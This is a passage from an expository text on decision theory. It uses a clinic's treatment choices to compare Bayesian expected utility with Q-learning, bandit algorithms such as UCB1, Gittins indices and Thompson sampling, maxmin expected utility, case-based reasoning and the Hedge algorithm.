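Picking the smaller number in each row gives the policy of treating only after a positive result. The physician calculated the same expected losses from her posteriors, but the clinic estimates them without posteriors, by averaging the losses it observes. About 180 in every 260 patients with a positive result are sick, so the average loss from sending them home tends towards 10 × 180/260. This average is already weighted by how often patients with a positive result are sick, which the physician worked out with Bayes' rule.

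Anyone who knows that the penalty for a missed case is 10 can divide 6.92 by 10 to recover the posterior of 0.692. The clinic's table therefore encodes the posterior, but the clinic only compares the two numbers in each row and never uses either as a probability.

The averages are reliable only for acts that the clinic keeps trying. A clinic might try each act once after each result and from then on always pick the one with the lower average loss. If the first patient it sends home after a negative result is sick, which has a probability of 0.027, the average loss for withholding is 10. The loss from treating is never more than 2, so the clinic will never send such a patient home again. It ends up treating everyone and losing 1.60 per patient instead of 0.36.

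A common remedy, called ε-greedy, is to pick an act at random with some small probability ε and otherwise pick the act that currently looks best. In a clinic, the random picks can harm patients. About seven in ten patients with a positive result are sick, and sending one home yields 6.31 less utility on average than treating her.

### Q-learning

An act's immediate loss is a poor guide when one choice leads to another. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with this by estimating action values. An action value is the expected total reward of taking an act in a situation and then following a given policy, here the best one. Suppose an agent takes act a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then sets

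Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the acts a′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the score moves, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The expression in square brackets is a fresh estimate of the act's worth, made up of the reward just received and the best score on record for the next state.

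In the version of the clinic where ordering the test adds 0.5 to the loss, the clinic uses the smallest score where the formula has the largest, because it counts losses. It doesn't need to discount within a single visit. Suppose its scores for the choices after the test have settled, its score for ordering the test is 1.00, and its step size is 0.1. If the next patient tests negative, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77, and the score falls to 0.977. If she tests positive, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.615 = 1.115, and the score rises to 1.012. Negative results are more common, so the score tends to fall, and with ever smaller steps it settles at 0.86, the same number the planner got by solving the decision tree. Treating without a test has a score near 1.60, so the clinic learns to order the test without storing the 0.26 probability of a positive result.

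*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives conditions under which the scores converge to the optimal action values with probability 1. There must be finitely many states and acts, with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The next state must depend only on the current state and act, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that sees only part of the state. The learner must try every act in every state infinitely often, but its choices during training can otherwise be bad, even random. The step sizes used for each act in each state must have an infinite sum, while their squares must have a finite one. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition, but a constant step of 0.1 does not.

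In their proof, Regehr and Ayoub construct an imaginary environment from the learner's history. Taking an act in a given state of this environment replays a past occasion when the learner took that act in that state, chosen at random with weights that depend on the step sizes. The learner's scores always equal the optimal action values of the imaginary environment, whose transition probabilities approach the real ones over time. An observer could therefore say that the learner plans with probabilities estimated from experience, but these would be as-if probabilities, since the learner keeps only its scores.

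### Adjusting the policy directly

A learner can also do without action values. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as a search for a policy with the highest expected total reward. Policy-gradient methods search by changing a policy slightly in whichever direction improves it.

Suppose the clinic treats patients who test positive with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ moves q towards 1. Its expected loss for these patients is 0.615q + 6.923(1 − q), and the slope of this loss with respect to θ is

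q(1 − q) · (0.615 − 6.923).

The clinic can't calculate the slope because it doesn't know the two expected losses. But after each patient it can observe the actual loss L and adjust θ by

−η · L · (1 − q) if it treated her, or +η · L · q if it sent her home,

where η is a small positive number. Treating happens with probability q and withholding with probability 1 − q, so the average adjustment is η · q(1 − q) · (6.923 − 0.615). This is −η times the slope, which is the direction that reduces the expected loss. Every loss pushes the clinic away from the act it has just taken, and withholding brings larger losses, so the clinic gradually treats more of these patients. At q = 1/2 the average adjustment is 1.58η.

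The probability q measures how often the clinic treats, not how confident anyone is that a patient is sick. An outsider could not recover the posterior of 0.692 from q, because q would rise towards 1 for any posterior above the treatment threshold of 1/6. Of the three methods, this one retains the least information about the probabilities behind the rewards. Its guarantees also tend to be weaker. In larger problems, small improvements can end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do better.

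### The cost of learning

Q-learning's convergence theorem describes what the scores converge to, but not how much reward the agent loses while learning. Regret measures that loss as the total expected shortfall compared with always taking the best act. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (2020) calls regret "a fundamentally different goal" from convergence.

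Researchers usually study regret in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The clinic faces one bandit problem after positive results and another after negative ones. A greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, can give up on the best arm after a single bad trial. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this as the reason its regret generally grows in proportion to the number of plays. The regret of an ε-greedy learner with a constant ε grows in the same way, because the learner never stops making random choices.

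Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule called UCB1 that avoids both faults. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. After trying each arm once, the learner always picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 · ln t / n),

where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number of times it has played that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner plays the arm and slowly grows while the learner neglects it, so the learner never abandons an arm for good. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret after N plays is at most

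8 · Σ (ln N / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the best arm's average reward and another arm's, and both sums run over the inferior arms. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that the regret of any method that works across a whole family of such problems must grow at least logarithmically, so UCB1 can be improved only by a constant factor.

The theorem needs no prior and holds whatever the true frequencies are. It applies to the clinic if the losses are divided by 10 and counted as missing reward. Over 100,000 positive results, UCB1 would send home at most 236 patients on average. Over 100,000 negative results, it would treat at most about 3,285 on average. This bound is higher because the two acts differ less in average loss, which makes them harder to tell apart. For the first 2,200 or so negative results, the bound exceeds the number of patients and so guarantees nothing.

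These are worst-case figures, and a learner may do much better. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a version of UCB1 that calculates its bonus differently did substantially better than the original, although they could not prove a bound for it. A version of ε-greedy that explores less over time was almost always the best when they tuned it to the problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they didn't.

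Greedy learning can also do well if there are many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that its regret then grows more slowly than the number of plays, and recommends greedy methods for such problems in practice. A learner that drops an arm after poor rewards still has plenty of good ones left. The clinic has only two acts, so this doesn't help it.

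### Eventual success and the best first choice

A learner can do well in the long run without being Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality also depends on its first choices. Take, for example, a bandit problem with two arms and only two pulls. One arm is known to succeed with probability 0.55. The other arm's chance of success is unknown, and the agent has a uniform prior over it, meaning it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

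The unknown arm has an expected chance of 0.5, which looks worse than 0.55. But trying it provides information. After a success, its expected chance rises to 2/3 and the agent should pull it again. After a failure, it falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch. Starting with the unknown arm is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

successes, compared with 1.10 for pulling the known arm twice. A learner that starts with estimates of 0.5 and 0.55 and follows the higher one never tries the unknown arm, however many pulls it has.

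Over two pulls this mistake loses only 0.008 successes, but the loss grows with the number of pulls. An agent that found out the unknown arm's true chance of success would use that arm whenever the chance was above 0.55. Averaged over the uniform prior, its success rate would be 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.775 = 0.651, whereas the greedy learner's rate stays at 0.55 forever.

| Method | Expected successes in two pulls | Successes per pull in the long run |
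|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy for the number of pulls | 1.108 | 0.651 |
| Following current estimates | 1.100 | 0.550 |
| Thompson sampling (explained below) | 1.074 | 0.651 |
| UCB1 | 1.050 | 0.651 |

UCB1 does worst over two pulls because it cannot use the known chance of 0.55 and tries each arm once. In the long run it does as well as the best method, and the greedy learner does worst. An algorithm with a logarithmic regret bound can therefore still make poor early choices.

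Conversely, a Bayes-optimal agent can settle permanently on the worse arm. Suppose the unknown arm's true chance of success is 0.9, but it begins with a run of failures. After enough of them, an agent that values early rewards more than late ones will switch to the known arm. It then learns nothing more about the other arm, so it has no reason to return. Its choice was the best one under its prior, but it averages 0.35 fewer successes per pull than the other arm would give. Someone who makes a single decision, or cares mostly about the near future, should want the Bayesian guarantee if the prior is credible. Someone running a website that shows millions of advertisements has more reason to care about regret.

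### Methods that use a posterior to explore

O'Donoghue, in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, points out that action values summarise expected rewards but not the agent's uncertainty about them. A bandit arm valued at 0.5 after two trials looks the same as one valued at 0.5 after two thousand, though the first is much more worth exploring. UCB1 accounts for this uncertainty by counting how often each arm has been tried, while Bayesian methods use a posterior.

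A Bayesian can treat a bandit as one large planning problem in which the current posterior serves as the state, and in principle solve it by working backwards from the last pull. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that the exact solution is usually intractable. John Gittins found a way round this for agents who discount future rewards at a constant rate and have no last pull. He gave each arm an index that depends only on that arm:

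index = the highest value, over all rules for when to stop, of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls until stopping).

*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price per pull at which it is still worth continuing to play. In the two-pull bandit with no discounting, suppose the agent pulls the unknown arm once and pulls it again only after a success. It expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833 successes in 1.5 pulls, or 0.556 per pull. This is slightly above the known arm's 0.55, so the unknown arm is barely worth trying. With ten pulls left, the agent could keep pulling until the first failure and expect 2.02 successes in 2.93 pulls, or 0.69 per pull. It should then try the unknown arm even if the known one succeeds 68% of the time.

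According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), a policy in Gittins's setting is optimal if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent and that an arm's state changes only when the agent pulls it, and it often fails in more general problems. It can fail even when the number of pulls is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which the index strategy picks the second arm once its prior mean exceeds about 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal policy picks it only above about 0.116. The paper finds the two methods almost indistinguishable in practice, at least with two arms and few pulls.

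An agent can follow the Gittins index without computing a probability. With a uniform prior and arms that either succeed or fail, the posterior depends only on how many successes and failures each arm has had. A statistician can therefore tabulate the index for every pair of counts, as *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) does for a discount factor of 0.99. A nurse choosing between two treatments can then tally past results, look up the index for each treatment, and choose the one with the higher index. Her tally encodes the posterior, and the statistician has already used the prior to calculate the table.

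Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses the posterior to guide exploration. Before each choice, the agent draws a random value for each arm's chance of success from its posterior for that arm, and picks the arm with the highest draw. It then updates the posterior for the chosen arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that has had 600 successes in 1,000 trials of one arm, 400 in 1,000 trials of another, and two in five trials of a third. A greedy agent would stay with the first arm. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third. It therefore keeps exploring the third arm but almost never tries the second. An ε-greedy agent would divide its random trials equally among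 all three.

In the two-pull bandit, Thompson sampling tries the unknown arm first with probability 0.45 and has an expected total of 1.074 successes, fewer than the greedy learner. So an agent can store explicit probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule and base every choice on them, yet fail to maximise expected utility. The main justification for the method is its long-run performance. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that the method's regret grows only logarithmically.

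The Bayesian and non-Bayesian approaches become more similar when agents are patient. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Russo (2019) proves that for arms with bell-curve rewards, the Gittins index approaches a Bayesian version of the upper confidence bound as the agent comes to value future rewards almost as much as present ones. Priors also matter less in the long run. O'Donoghue reports that a wrong prior multiplies an agent's regret by some factor, but regret still grows more slowly than the number of plays as long as the prior doesn't exclude the truth.

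### Habit, inference and consistency

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no reasoning can justify the step from past experience to expectations about the future. He thought people learn by custom, much as animals do when someone rewards or punishes them. On this view, a learner only has to become more inclined to do what has worked. It doesn't need to follow rules of logic or probability, or even to know that it is learning.

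In a simple model of learning from rewards, a learner has an urn that starts with one ball for each act. It draws a ball at random, takes the corresponding act, and returns the ball along with extra balls for that act in proportion to the payoff. If each act has a fixed, positive average payoff and one act is best, the probability of choosing that act is certain to approach 1. Alan Beggs proved in 2005 that this also holds when payoffs vary over time, provided one act's expected payoff always exceeds the others' by at least some fixed factor.

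The same process can select among ways of learning. Suppose an animal looks for food in one of two boxes, staying with a box after finding food there and switching after finding none. If the food is always in the same box, this rule has an average success rate of 95% over ten tries. If instead each new piece of food has a two-thirds chance of being in the better box, the rule succeeds only five times in nine, compared with six in nine for always choosing the better box. A learner that treats its learning rules as acts and reinforces the successful ones can come to use each rule where it works. Bayes' rule might be one of them. The learner would then conditionalise because doing so had worked in the past, without accepting any argument that rationality requires it.

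A Bayesian can object that this explains how learning might succeed but gives no reason to trust it. That is a fair description of Hume's position, but Bayesians have a similar problem with priors. The newcomer who thought that 70% of her patients were sick had no better justification for her confidence. Learning from rewards can also be slow in practice, because early good luck can fill the urn with balls for an inferior act, and the learner may take a very long time to recover.

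Huttegger (2017) argues in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a book on the foundations of learning, that reinforcement learning is closer to Bayesian reasoning than it looks. He studies learners that attend only to payoffs and ignore information about states of the world. He shows that their basic learning rule follows from general principles, much as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rules of inductive logic do.

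The resemblance is visible in the formulas. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen k sick patients among n gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being sick. In the urn model, the probability of choosing an act is

(initial weight + total payoff from that act) / (sum of the same quantity over all acts).

Both are a starting weight plus accumulated experience, divided by a total. Only the totals matter, so the order of experiences doesn't affect the result. Huttegger derives the urn rule from this kind of symmetry and Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative probability of choosing one act over another doesn't depend on what other acts are available. He concludes that Bayesian and reinforcement learners use different information but share core principles of consistency and symmetry.

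This is a good defence against the charge that reinforcement is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the learner maximises expected utility. An urn learner with overwhelming evidence for treatment will still occasionally draw the ball for withholding it. Huttegger accepts in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2017) that such models often can't be reconciled with maximising expected utility.

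The poorer information can also harm patients, because a learner that records only payoffs has to send sick people home to find out how bad it is to withhold treatment after a positive result. A physician who knows the clinic's losses can work this out without ever withholding treatment, since she learns about both acts from each patient she treats. If treating a patient results in a loss of 2, the patient was healthy, and sending the patient home would have resulted in no loss. If treating results in a loss of 0, the patient was sick, and sending the patient home would have resulted in a loss of 10.

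### When summed reward can stand for utility

All these methods maximise a sum or average of rewards, but they are supposed to maximise expected utility. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out what preferences must be like for this to be true.

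Suppose an agent has preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and acts, and among lotteries over histories. If these preferences meet four conditions set out by von Neumann and Morgenstern, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. As with Savage's axioms, the agent must rank all the lotteries consistently and, when comparing two, ignore whatever they have in common. Also, for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

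These conditions already allow one to define a reward, as the amount by which each new experience raises the utility of the whole history. But a reward of that kind may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent would need a complete memory to calculate it. For a reward that depends only on the latest experience, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same experience t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Together, the five conditions hold if and only if utility has the form

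u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for t.

The clinic's losses fit this form with γ = 1, because each patient's loss adds to the total. But suppose the ministry tolerates one missed case a year and closes the clinic after a second. One missed case then has a utility of zero, but two have a large negative utility. A reward that depends only on the latest patient can't represent this, because the formula gives two missed cases a utility of zero if each alone has a utility of zero. The clinic could solve this by letting the learner observe a running count of missed cases, so that the second missed case counts as a different experience from the first.

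*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that some reasonable goals violate even the first four conditions. Someone might regard happiness and justice as incomparable, whereas a single reward requires an exchange rate between them. A single reward also rules out some attitudes to risk. The objection applies as much to expected utility as to reward, so it doesn't count against reinforcement learning in particular.

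Even when the conditions hold, the rewards must be in the right units. The clinic's losses of 10 and 2 came from comparing lotteries, so averaging them makes sense. If the clinic recorded its costs in pounds instead, a learner would minimise average spending, which might be a poor substitute for what the clinic cares about. The learner also has to observe the losses. If sick patients sent home untreated go to another hospital and nobody tells the clinic, it will record a loss of zero for withholding treatment and learn to treat no one.

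## Theories that replace the expected-utility standard

A clinic that learns from its losses stores no prior, but expected utility is still the standard for judging it. Some theorists object to that standard and have proposed other measures of success. If an agent has no good way of settling on a single probability function, it seems odd to require it to maximise an average that depends on one.

### Small worlds and large ones

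Savage, whose axioms derive a probability from consistent preferences, meant his theory only for "small worlds", simplified problems that an agent can separate from the rest of her life. He thought it ridiculous to follow the proverb "look before you leap" literally, which would require an agent to compare every possible policy for the rest of her life and pick one today.

In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) describes a small world as one whose structure the agent fully knows. In a large world, the agent doesn't know or anticipate everything that might matter. He quotes Richard Price, the editor of Bayes's essay, who imagined a person just brought into the world who watches the sun set and has no idea whether it will return.

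The clinic is a small world because the physician can list the states (sick or healthy) and the results (positive or negative). Suppose a new, unidentified infection starts causing positive results. She could have allowed for this by adding a third state, "something else", with a prior of 1%. But she would have to invent the probability of a positive result in that state, which Bayes' rule requires, and the value of treating someone in it, which expected utility requires. These numbers hardly matter while the test behaves as expected. After a run of results that is improbable under both "sick" and "healthy", the third state dominates the calculation, and whom she treats depends on the numbers she invented.

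An agent may also know the possible states but have little idea how probable they are, like someone who can say only that between 1% and 70% of a district's patients are sick.

### Maxmin expected utility

The standard example, as described by the economics teaching site EconPort, is an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. The table also lists two bets that each cover two colours.

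| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. These choices don't maximise expected utility under any probabilities. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow pays the same in both two-colour bets. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people choose this way and don't wish to change, and called their behaviour deliberate and orderly.

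Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits such choices. The agent has a set C of priors instead of a single one, and values an act at

V(a) = the lowest value of Σ P(s) · U(a, s), over all the priors P in C.

She then picks the act with the highest V, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. Suppose C contains every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. Then V is 33.3 for red, 0 for black, 33.3 for "red or yellow" and 66.7 for "black or yellow". These values match the common choices.

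Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. On its own, a bet on black is worth 0, and so is a bet on yellow. If a fair coin decides between them, the agent wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 33.3. They also weakened the independence condition of standard theory, under which mixing two acts with a common third act never changes their ranking. They require this only when the third act has a constant outcome, because such an act can't offset the uncertainty in the other two. An agent who meets these and the more familiar conditions chooses as if she applied the maxmin rule to some set of priors, whereas Savage's agent chooses as if she had a single prior. The set is unique unless she is indifferent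 among all acts.

If the true frequencies correspond to a prior in C, the rule guarantees the agent an expected utility of at least V. In the district where between 1% and 70% of patients are sick, treating everyone has a worst-case expected loss of 1.98 per patient, treating no one 7.00, and treating only after a positive result 0.76. Of these three policies, a maxmin clinic would choose the last. It can lower its worst-case loss slightly by treating everyone with probability 2/7 and otherwise following the test, which has an expected loss of 0.714 whatever the share of sick patients. If that share turns out to be 20%, however, this mixed policy loses about twice as much as following the test alone, which would lose only 0.36.

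This policy, like every mixture of those two, is Bayes-optimal under a prior of 9/14, so a single maxmin choice may look the same as a Bayesian's choice under a pessimistic prior. The difference appears over several choices, because the prior that fits one may not fit the next. In the urn example, black must be less probable than red to fit the first choice but more probable than red to fit the second.

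A standard of rationality need not rank every pair of options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In the district, treating only after a positive result is objectively better than treating only after a negative one. The objective test can't rank it against treating everyone, which does better when 70% are sick and much worse when 1% are. The clinic must still choose, and it can use the maxmin rule to do so.

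### When new evidence reverses the plan

Maxmin agents have trouble with evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* with a version of the urn, here with the colours changed to match the table. The agent wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so and chooses whether to bet on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is equivalent to the "black or yellow" bet, worth 66.7, and planning to bet on red is equivalent to "red or yellow", worth 33.3, so she plans to bet on black.

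She hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule to every prior in her set. If a prior gave black a probability of b, the new probability of red is

(1/3) / (1/3 + b).

This is 1 when b = 0 and 1/3 when b = 2/3. Red is now worth at least 33.3, but black might be worth nothing, since every black-or-yellow ball could be yellow, so she bets on red. Before the draw, her uncertainty about black and yellow cancelled out, because together they made up exactly 60 balls. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, her uncertainty about black is no longer offset.

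She can lose money for certain in this way. Someone offers her either "red or yellow" outright or the chance to pay $1 and choose between red and black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays because she intends to bet on black, but then she switches to red. She ends up with "red or yellow" minus a dollar, whatever the colour of the ball.

If she foresaw the switch, she would avoid this, but she would then pay up to $33.30 not to hear whether the ball was yellow, so that she could stay with black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it once someone has explained it to her. They think a statistician who refused to look at free data would fail that test.

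Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent dislikes losing control of her later choice, not information itself. He changes the example so that information is useful. The agent chooses between the "red or yellow" bet and the bet on black, either straight away or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. Without the news, the best she can do is 33.3. With it, she can plan to take "red or yellow" if the ball is yellow and black if it isn't, which is worth 66.7. If she could bind herself to that plan, she would pay up to $33.30 for the news. If she can't, she knows she will take "red or yellow" whatever she hears, so the news is worth nothing to her.

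Siniscalchi compares the agent with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because a craving has a physical cause that reasoning can't remove, whereas an agent can revise her way of modelling uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to revise it and has kept her preferences. This is a fair defence against the charge of incoherence, but it is less reassuring for someone who must choose a rule for a clinic and doesn't yet have those preferences.

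Another response is to change the updating rule instead. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give rules that apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, selected according to both the choice problem and the evidence. In the urn example, the agent can discard every prior that gives black a probability below 1/6. After "not yellow", the probabilities of black and red then each lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Both bets are worth at least 33.3, so she has no reason to abandon black. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to several other models of choice with uncertain probabilities.

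Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs now depend on things that carry no information about the urn. Suppose she can pay a fee beforehand to raise the prize for yellow from nothing to $100. If the fee is $30, she pays it, and she bets on black after hearing "not yellow". If the fee is $40, she doesn't pay, and she bets on red after the same news. The $30 is already spent in the first case and her remaining options are the same in both, yet she bets differently. Siniscalchi shares some of their unease about such rules, but says the rules are meant to make beliefs depend on such things.

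His title refers to the choice that theorists face. They can't combine the full range of attitudes to ambiguity with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed a popular compromise, which restricts the sets of priors so that updating each prior never changes the agent's plan. For this urn and this news, the set would have to include priors that give red a probability other than 1/3, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

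Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose before and after a signal in a variation of the three-colour urn. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles and behaved like Bayesians, while most ambiguity-averse participants violated at least one. The experiment confirms that the conflict arises in practice, but it can't show which principle people ought to give up.

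Al-Najjar and Weinstein would give up the aversion to ambiguity. They suggest that people carry over a habit from situations in which somebody else can rig the odds, such as when a stranger offers a bet on an urn he has filled. Caution makes sense there but is a mistake in an honest experiment. This explains the urn well, but it doesn't give the physician the share of sick patients in her district. She can still avoid the reversal by choosing a complete plan with the maxmin rule and following it without updating. She would then have to accept, like other planners, that her later choices depend on possibilities the evidence has excluded.

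### Reasoning from similar cases

A maxmin agent still has to list the states and give each one a range of probabilities. In 1995 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory that needs neither. In case-based decision theory, an agent remembers past cases, each made up of a problem, the act she chose and the result. Faced with a new problem p, she scores each act by

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r), summed over remembered cases in which she chose a,

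where q is the old problem, r is its result, and s(p, q) measures how similar the two problems are. She picks the act with the highest score.

Suppose a patient arrives with an unfamiliar combination of symptoms. The physician remembers four cases that were somewhat alike.

| Treatment | Similarity to the new patient | Utility of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
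| Drug A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Drug A | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Drug B | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |

Drug A scores 4.6 and drug B scores 4.5, so the doctor prescribes A. She doesn't ask what disease the patient has or how probable it is. A drug she has never tried scores 0.

The zero of utility matters here, unlike in expected-utility theory. It represents her aspiration level, the result she regards as just good enough. If she keeps facing the same problem and drug A always has a utility of 1, its score keeps rising and she never tries another drug, even one that would have a utility of 5. She satisfices, or settles for an act that is good enough, so the theory guarantees no particular level of performance. Gilboa and Schmeidler later showed that an agent can learn to choose the best act in a repeated problem if she adjusts her aspiration level to her experience and occasionally sets it very high.

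Summing also gives drug A an advantage because it has been used more often. Gilboa and Schmeidler considered a variant that divides each score by the total similarity of its cases. Drug A then scores 4.6/1.7 = 2.71 and drug B scores 5, so the choice changes to drug B. This variant reduces to the clinic's running averages if all patients with a positive test are treated as fully similar to each other and entirely unlike those with a negative test.

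The physician has no single distribution over states that she uses for both drugs, though an observer could read the divided weights as probabilities. For drug A they are 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, as if the new patient had a 47% chance of turning out like the first. She relies on judgements of similarity for much of what a Bayesian gets from a prior, and they can be just as badly mistaken. They are often easier to make, because she can see that two patients are alike without having a list of everything that might be wrong with them.

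### Hedge

Case-based reasoning offers little protection when past cases mislead. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. The agent has N experts to choose from, where an expert is any policy or source of advice. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the agent picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows the advice. She then learns the loss ℓ that each expert would have incurred, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

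new weight = old weight × e^(−η · ℓ),

where η, the learning rate, is a positive number that controls how fast she reacts.

The clinic can treat its four policies as experts, because it can tell from each patient's loss whether she was sick, and so work out what every policy would have lost. It divides losses by 10 to fit the scale. For 1,000 patients, the learning rate that gives the best guarantee is about 0.105. If a sick patient tests positive, "treat never" and "treat only if negative" would both have left her untreated, so their weights fall by 10%. If a healthy patient tests negative, "treat always" and "treat only if negative" would have treated her needlessly, so their weights fall by about 2%.

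Let L be the agent's expected total loss over T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. Regret here is L − L*. The proof that regret stays small works by tracking the experts' total weight.

1. The total weight is never less than the best expert's own weight, which ends at e^(−η · L*).
2. In each round, the total is multiplied by the weighted average of e^(−η · ℓ). By an inequality due to Hoeffding, that average is at most e^(−η · m + η²/8), where m is the agent's expected loss in the round. The total started at N, so it ends at no more than N · e^(−η · L + η² · T/8).
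3. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + η · T/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 · ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) · ln N).

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34, or 3.4% of the largest possible loss. With a million experts, it rises only to 83. For the clinic's four policies and 1,000 patients, the bound is 26.3, or 263 on the original scale, which is 0.26 per patient. With 100,000 patients and a suitably smaller learning rate, the bound per patient falls to 0.026.

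The proof doesn't use the disease's frequency or assume that it is stable. The only randomness comes from the agent's choice of expert, and the losses in a round must not depend on which expert she draws. If the patients come from a fixed distribution, the clinic's average loss approaches that of the policy with the highest expected utility among the four. If they don't, the clinic may have no expected utility to maximise, but its regret is still bounded. UCB1's guarantee, by contrast, assumes stable averages.

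The no-regret standard is modest. If the disease is common all winter and disappears in spring, the clinic only has to do nearly as well as the best single policy for the whole period, even though switching policies in March would have been better. If all the experts are bad, an agent that meets the standard does badly too.

### Whether the weights are probabilities

Hedge has a closer connection with Bayes' rule than its guarantee suggests. Let the experts make forecasts instead of recommending treatments. Three of them forecast the chance that the next patient is sick, and they always say 1%, 20% and 70%. An expert's logarithmic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gave to what actually happened. With a learning rate of 1, the weight is multiplied by

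e^(−(−ln p)) = p.

Each expert's weight is therefore the product of the probabilities that the expert gave to everything observed so far. Dividing each weight by the total gives its share, which equals the posterior of a Bayesian who started with equal credence in the three forecasts. After one sick patient, the shares are 0.011, 0.220 and 0.769. If the next patient is healthy, they become 0.026, 0.421 and 0.553.

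The square-root bound doesn't apply to logarithmic losses, which can exceed 1, but a better bound does. If the agent forecasts the weighted average, which is 0.47 after those two patients, her total logarithmic loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N, or 1.10 for three experts, however many patients she sees. This is because the probability of the whole sequence under her forecasts is the average of its probabilities under the three experts' forecasts, and that average is at least a third of the largest.

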